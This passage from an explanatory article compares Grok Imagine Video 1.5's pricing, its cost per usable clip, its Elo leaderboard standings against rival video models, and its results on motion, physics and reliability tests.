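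Those comparisons are now out of date, since OpenAI had scheduled Sora's API to close in September. They also left out Google's cheaper models. In spring, *Build with Veo 3.1 Lite, our most cost-effective video generation model* introduced a budget version of Veo at less than half the cost of Veo 3.1 Fast. Google charged one customer $0.40 for an eight-second 720p clip made with it, or $0.05 a second. The customer complained on Google's developer forum, in *Veo 3.1 Lite pricing shows "$0.05 per video"*, that Google's menu had listed $0.05 as the price of a whole video. Eight seconds of Video 1.5 at the same resolution cost $1.12. The customer's post doesn't mention sound, so this may not be a like-for-like comparison, but it weakens RCTV's claim that xAI undercut every competing model with audio.

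By November, xAI's standard model was no longer cheap even compared with Google's newer ones. Google made Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash generally available at $0.07 a second for 720p, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15 seconds* (2026). That is half of xAI's $0.14 for the same resolution and maximum length. Google had cut the price by 30%, so the previous version had cost about $0.10, also less than xAI's.

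Both prices probably include sound. *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update with Video API*, an earlier article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a fast Google model for developers that turns images into video with synchronized sound. The model seems to be an earlier version of Omni Flash, and Google is unlikely to have removed sound from the newer one.

Google's pricing also suits the many video makers who already draft at low resolution, because they can pay to enlarge only the draft they approve. With Video 1.5, a developer can try ideas at 480p, but getting the chosen clip at 1080p means generating it again, and the new clip may not move in the same way.

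Chinese companies were cutting prices at the same time. An October article in 钛媒体 described prices falling from whole yuan to hundredths of a yuan. Shengshu Technology had launched a preview of its Vidu Q4 model at prices starting from 0.09 yuan a second, a little over one US cent. No resolution was stated for that starting price, so it can't be compared directly with xAI's rates. Kuaishou had promised a lower price for its fast new model, Kling 4.0 Flash, but hadn't announced what developers would pay.

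Lite looks like xAI's response to a market in which $0.14 a second had become expensive. To undercut Google at 720p, Lite would have to cost less than $0.07 a second, which is plausible given its starting price.

### The cost of a clip worth keeping

All of these prices are for attempts, and some attempts aren't usable. If the card firm keeps one clip in three, it pays for three clips to get one:

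| Model and resolution | One attempt | One usable clip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lite, 480p | $0.21 | $0.63 |
| Older model, 720p | $0.70 | $2.11 |
| Video 1.5, 480p | $0.81 | $2.43 |
| Video 1.5, 720p | $1.41 | $4.23 |
| Video 1.5, 1080p | $2.51 | $7.53 |

The one-in-three keep rate is an assumption, and nobody has published a measured rate for Video 1.5. The cost of each kept clip is the price of an attempt divided by the share of clips the firm keeps. The 720p clip costs $2.82 if the firm keeps one in two, and $7.05 if it keeps one in five.

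These are averages, and a single order can cost much more. If each attempt has an independent one-in-three chance of success, the chance that three in a row fail is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 30%. To be at least 95% sure of getting one good clip, the firm would have to budget for eight attempts, which cost $11.28 at 720p. A firm that charges $5 for a 720p animated card would make money on most orders but lose money on those that need four or more attempts.

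Some of the failures may come from moderation. EmpirioLabs doesn't bill for a request that fails before the model makes any video, but it does bill for a finished clip that the content filter then blocks, a rule it attributes to xAI's policy. The card firm could therefore pay $1.41 for a clip it never sees. Resubmitting a blocked request unchanged risks a second charge.

The share of clips that are usable can matter more than the price per second. Video 1.5 costs twice as much as the older model at 720p, so it costs less per usable clip if its clips are usable more than twice as often. If the firm kept one in three clips from Video 1.5 and one in seven from the older model, a usable clip would cost $4.23 with Video 1.5 and $4.91 with the older model.

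At 480p, the firm could generate eleven attempts with Lite for $2.31, slightly less than the cost of three with the standard model. Checking the clips adds labor costs. If an employee who earns $24 an hour spends two minutes checking each clip and adjusting the prompt, every attempt costs another $0.80, which brings Lite to $1.01 and the standard model to $1.61. Lite is then cheaper only if it needs fewer than about 1.6 times as many attempts, so the standard model could easily cost less for a business that checks every clip by hand.

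## How viewers ranked the model

Grok Imagine Video 1.5 started at the top of Arena's public ranking of image-to-video models in June 2026. Arena (2026) is a website where people vote between AI models. By 1 December the model was 11th, and most of those above it had come out in the meantime.

### How a blind vote works

Suppose a voter uploads a photo of a garden and asks for the roses to sway. The site sends the photo and request to two models and shows both clips without naming the models. The voter picks the better clip, which counts as a win for the model that made it. The site calculates each model's rating from thousands of these votes, spread over many pairs of models.

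Reports on Grok Imagine most often cite the leaderboards run by Arena and Artificial Analysis, which use different voters. On Arena, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote on the clips. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records this rule in its 10 March entry. Before that, other members of Arena's Discord community could vote too. Arena also filters out duplicate votes, votes in which a model's identity leaked, and votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns.

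For clips with sound, Artificial Analysis counts only votes from what it calls "validated private evaluators" (*AA-Video-I2V v1.1*). Its ratings without sound also include public votes from before 2026. Unlike Arena voters, who know what they wanted from the clip, the evaluators may be judging someone else's request. Both methods are reasonable, but they could favour different models.

### What a gap in Elo means

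The ratings are Elo scores, a system first used for chess players. Only the gap between two scores has a meaning:

expected share of votes = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Arena's June announcement, reproduced on the website traeai, put the preview 52 points above the older Grok model at the same resolution. Arena called this a "massive" improvement, but with a 52-point lead, voters would be expected to prefer the preview's clip only about 57% of the time, based on the formula 1/(1 + 10^(−52/400)).

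The formula predicts how often people prefer a clip, not how strongly. A model could reach 57% by being slightly better almost every time, with some voters missing the difference, or by being much better on a few kinds of picture and equal on the rest.

PonPon's *AI Video Benchmarks Explained* advises readers to treat models within 30 to 50 points of each other as essentially tied. That is sensible for someone choosing a model for one clip, but PonPon also calls small gaps noise, which isn't quite right. With enough votes, a leaderboard can reliably detect a 35-point gap, which predicts that the higher-rated model will get 55% of the votes between the two, though that advantage may not be worth paying for.

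### The results in June

On Arena, the preview beat ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse. Those two models had led the same board in spring with 1,454 and 1,444 points, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

The preview also ranked first for image-to-video on a third leaderboard, Design Arena, with 1,357 points on 8 June. Blockchain.News' *Grok Imagine Video tops Design Arena* (2026) bases this result on a post by Grok's own account, which is weaker evidence than a copy of the leaderboard.

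The model did less well on Artificial Analysis. RCTV reported on 8 June that it had entered the image-to-video ranking in second place. Two weeks later, RCTV reported scores for clips with sound of 1,194 for Seedance 2.0, 1,113 for Grok and 1,092 for Alibaba's Wan 2.7.

Grok was therefore 81 points behind the leader, Seedance. Its expected share of the votes between the two is 1/(1 + 10^(81/400)), or about 39%, against 61% for Seedance. That is a clearer difference than the one between Grok's old and new models.

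#### The mistaken score of 1,404

Several reports nevertheless ranked version 1.5 first on Artificial Analysis. KOCPC's *xAI Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Tops Global Rankings* (2026) reported its score as 1,404 ±6, and RCTV later repeated 1,404 as the model's debut score.

The number almost certainly belongs to the older model on the other board. On 6 March, almost three months before the preview, Arena (2026) listed an xAI model in first place with that same score, 1,404 ±6. KOCPC also gave the improvement as 52 points, the figure from Arena's announcement. KOCPC seems to have combined the announcement with an old Arena score and put the wrong board's name on both.

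Grok Imagine 1.0 debuted in first place on Artificial Analysis for both text-to-video and image-to-video, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. Someone who half remembered that result could easily have attributed it to version 1.5.

### Why scores from different boards don't compare

Each board's scale has its own arbitrary starting point. Adding 300 points to every model's score on a board would change neither the gaps between models nor the predictions based on those gaps.

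Comparing the older Grok model's scores across boards gives a nonsensical result. It had 1,404 points on Arena in March and 1,333 on Artificial Analysis in early April, according to Magic Hour (2026). If both scores were on the same scale, the formula would give the model a 60% chance of beating itself, when the chance should be 50%.

Scores from one organization can also stop being comparable when it changes its reference model. Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* fixed Seedance 1.5 Pro at 1,000 points in a table from around August, but fixed Kling 3.0 Pro at 1,000 in the autumn version. Version 1.5's score fell from 1,111 to 1,067 between the two tables, even though its lead over Kling 3.0 Pro grew from 39 points to 67.

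Besides scale, the boards differ in their voters, prompts and models, so a model can rank first on one and second on another in the same month.

### Better with the sound off

Artificial Analysis rates image-to-video models separately with and without sound. Around August, version 1.5 was fourth in both categories, which hides a large difference in how close it was to its competitors:

| Model | With sound | Without sound |
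| --- | --- | --- |
| Seedance 2.0 | 1,191 | 1,337 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 1,111 | 1,328 |
| Older `grok-imagine-video` | 1,076 | 1,325 |

The columns use separate scales, so scores can only be compared within a column. Without sound, viewers liked Grok's clips about as much as Seedance's. Grok was nine points behind, which predicts that it would get 49% of the votes against Seedance. With sound, viewers preferred Seedance, which was 80 points ahead.

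More surprisingly, the last row shows that version 1.5 led the older model by 35 points with sound but by only three without, a gap too small to tell them apart. On this board, most of the improvement that viewers noticed seems to have been in the sound. xAI had also promised better motion and physics, but the votes on silent videos give little support to that claim.

Version 1.5's 52-point gain on Arena may not contradict this. Arena ranks silent clips and clips with sound on one board, where Veo 3 and "Veo 3 (Audio)" have separate entries, so better sound could account for part of the gain. Arena's voters may also have seen an improvement in the picture that the evaluators didn't.

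The best model for the greeting-card firm therefore depends on the card. If the firm plans to lay its own music over a garden scene, the older model's video may look just as good to customers at half the price. Version 1.5 is the safer choice if a cartoon grandmother has to sing "Happy Birthday".

A comparison by RCTV (2026) from early June showed the same split, ranking "Grok Imagine" 15th with sound and fifth without. Those rankings are probably for the older model, since version 1.5 was second with sound that month.

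### The standing in late 2026

On 1 December, Arena's board had 51 models and about 2.7 million votes. Version 1.5 had 1,453 points at 720p. These were the ten models ahead of it, with the share of votes the formula predicts for Grok against each:

| Rank | Model | Score | Expected share for Grok |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 1,510 | 42% |
| 2 | Kling 4.0 | 1,498 | 44% |
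| 3 | MiniMax H3 | 1,495 | 44% |
| 4 | Seedance 2.5 | 1,495 | 44% |
| 5 | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | 1,488 | 45% |
| 6 | Wan 3.0 | 1,483 | 46% |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 | 1,479 | 46% |
| 8 | SkyReels V4 | 1,477 | 47% |
| 9 | Gemini Omni Flash | 1,466 | 48% |
| 10 | HiDream-O1-Video | 1,457 | 49% |

Eleventh place sounds worse than it is. Even against the leader, Grok should win about two votes in five.

At least seven of the ten joined the board after the preview ranked first in June. The effect of new competition is even clearer for the older Grok model. An xAI model, probably the 720p version of that older model, led the board in March with 1,404 points. In December the 720p version had 1,410 points but ranked 15th.

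But new releases don't explain why Seedance 2.0 is on the list. The preview beat Seedance in June, but by December Seedance was 26 points ahead of Grok. Early scores are based on fewer votes and can change as more people try a model. Arena labels some scores "preliminary" when it has tested a model anonymously before release, and removes the label once it has enough new votes.

The autumn table from Artificial Analysis is broadly similar. In the ranking for video with sound, version 1.5 was ninth with 1,067 points, give or take 17. MiniMax H3 led with 1,140, closely followed by FLUX 3 Max, Seedance 2.5, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 and Wan 3.0. The top seven were too close to rank definitively, but Grok was clearly below them. Its score implies that it would win about 40% of the votes against MiniMax H3.

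MiniMax H3 also has open weights, so anyone can download it and run it on suitable computers. A customer worried about xAI's commitment after the November layoffs could move to this model, which viewers rank higher and which its maker can't switch off.

### What the votes leave out

Voters judge one clip at a time, so their votes don't measure whether a face stays the same from one clip to the next. The card firm's birthday scene has three clips, and the child's face has to match in all of them. A model could win most of the votes and still be a poor choice for that scene.

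Voters compare finished clips, so they presumably never see requests that fail or that moderation blocks. A model that refused every tenth photograph could therefore have the same Elo score as one that refused none. The votes also don't show how many attempts a customer needs to get a usable clip. A model that wins 57% of comparisons might produce a usable clip on 80% of attempts or on 20%.

Arena's log through 26 October has no entry for Video 1.5 Fast, the version in the Grok apps. It does have a text-to-video entry for `grok-imagine-video-1.5-agent`, added in September. Arena tested the preview in June and listed the standard model in December, both at 720p, so the votes don't cover 1080p clips either. Artificial Analysis plans to use 1080p clips on its next silent board.

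### Tests of motion, physics and speed

OpenRouter, a gateway that sells access to many companies' models, has compared video models on a shared set of prompts. OpenRouter's *SpaceXSI* (2026) gives version 1.5's place on twelve of them, among 27 to 29 models. Every place is a tie:

| What the clip had to show | Place |
| --- | --- |
| A traffic light changing in a set order | 1st |
| A ball bouncing down an upward escalator | 1st |
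| A shop sign that stays readable as the camera approaches | 1st |
| A person walking out of the frame, otherwise unchanged | 1st |
| One full circle around a statue | 2nd |
| A man and his matching reflection | 4th |
| Eight dominoes falling in a chain | 7th |
| An orange knocking over a glass of water | 15th |
| Five candles going out from left to right | 17th |
| A crowd standing perfectly still while flags move | 22nd |
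| A woman passing behind a pillar in the same clothes | 22nd |
| Steam rising from a mug while everything else stays still | 25th |

In the physics tests, Grok did well with the ball, fairly well with the dominoes and only moderately with the spilled water. It did worst when most of the picture had to stay still, which may mean that it tends to add unwanted movement. That would be a nuisance for the card firm, whose customers often want a photograph to move only a little.

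One prompt per skill is weak evidence because results vary so much between attempts. Most of these prompts also start from text alone. For those, xAI's image model draws the opening frame, so it is partly responsible for the correctly spelled sign. Only the prompts about the mug and the person leaving the frame clearly start from a supplied picture, and Grok came 25th on one and tied for first on the other.

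OpenRouter also measures how the service performs for its customers. Over three days in late 2026, it got a result from the model 98.13% of the time, counting errors and empty responses as failures. This is slightly lower than the 99.03% that Opper took from xAI's status reports, although the two figures cover different periods.

Speed had apparently improved since June. OpenRouter's median wait was 32 seconds, and the standard model produced about 27 seconds of video per minute of waiting. xAI's June figure for Fast was six seconds of video in about 25 seconds, or about 14 seconds per minute. The standard model may therefore have become faster than Fast was at launch. But OpenRouter's customers choose their own settings, and if many choose 480p, the comparison overstates the standard model's speed.
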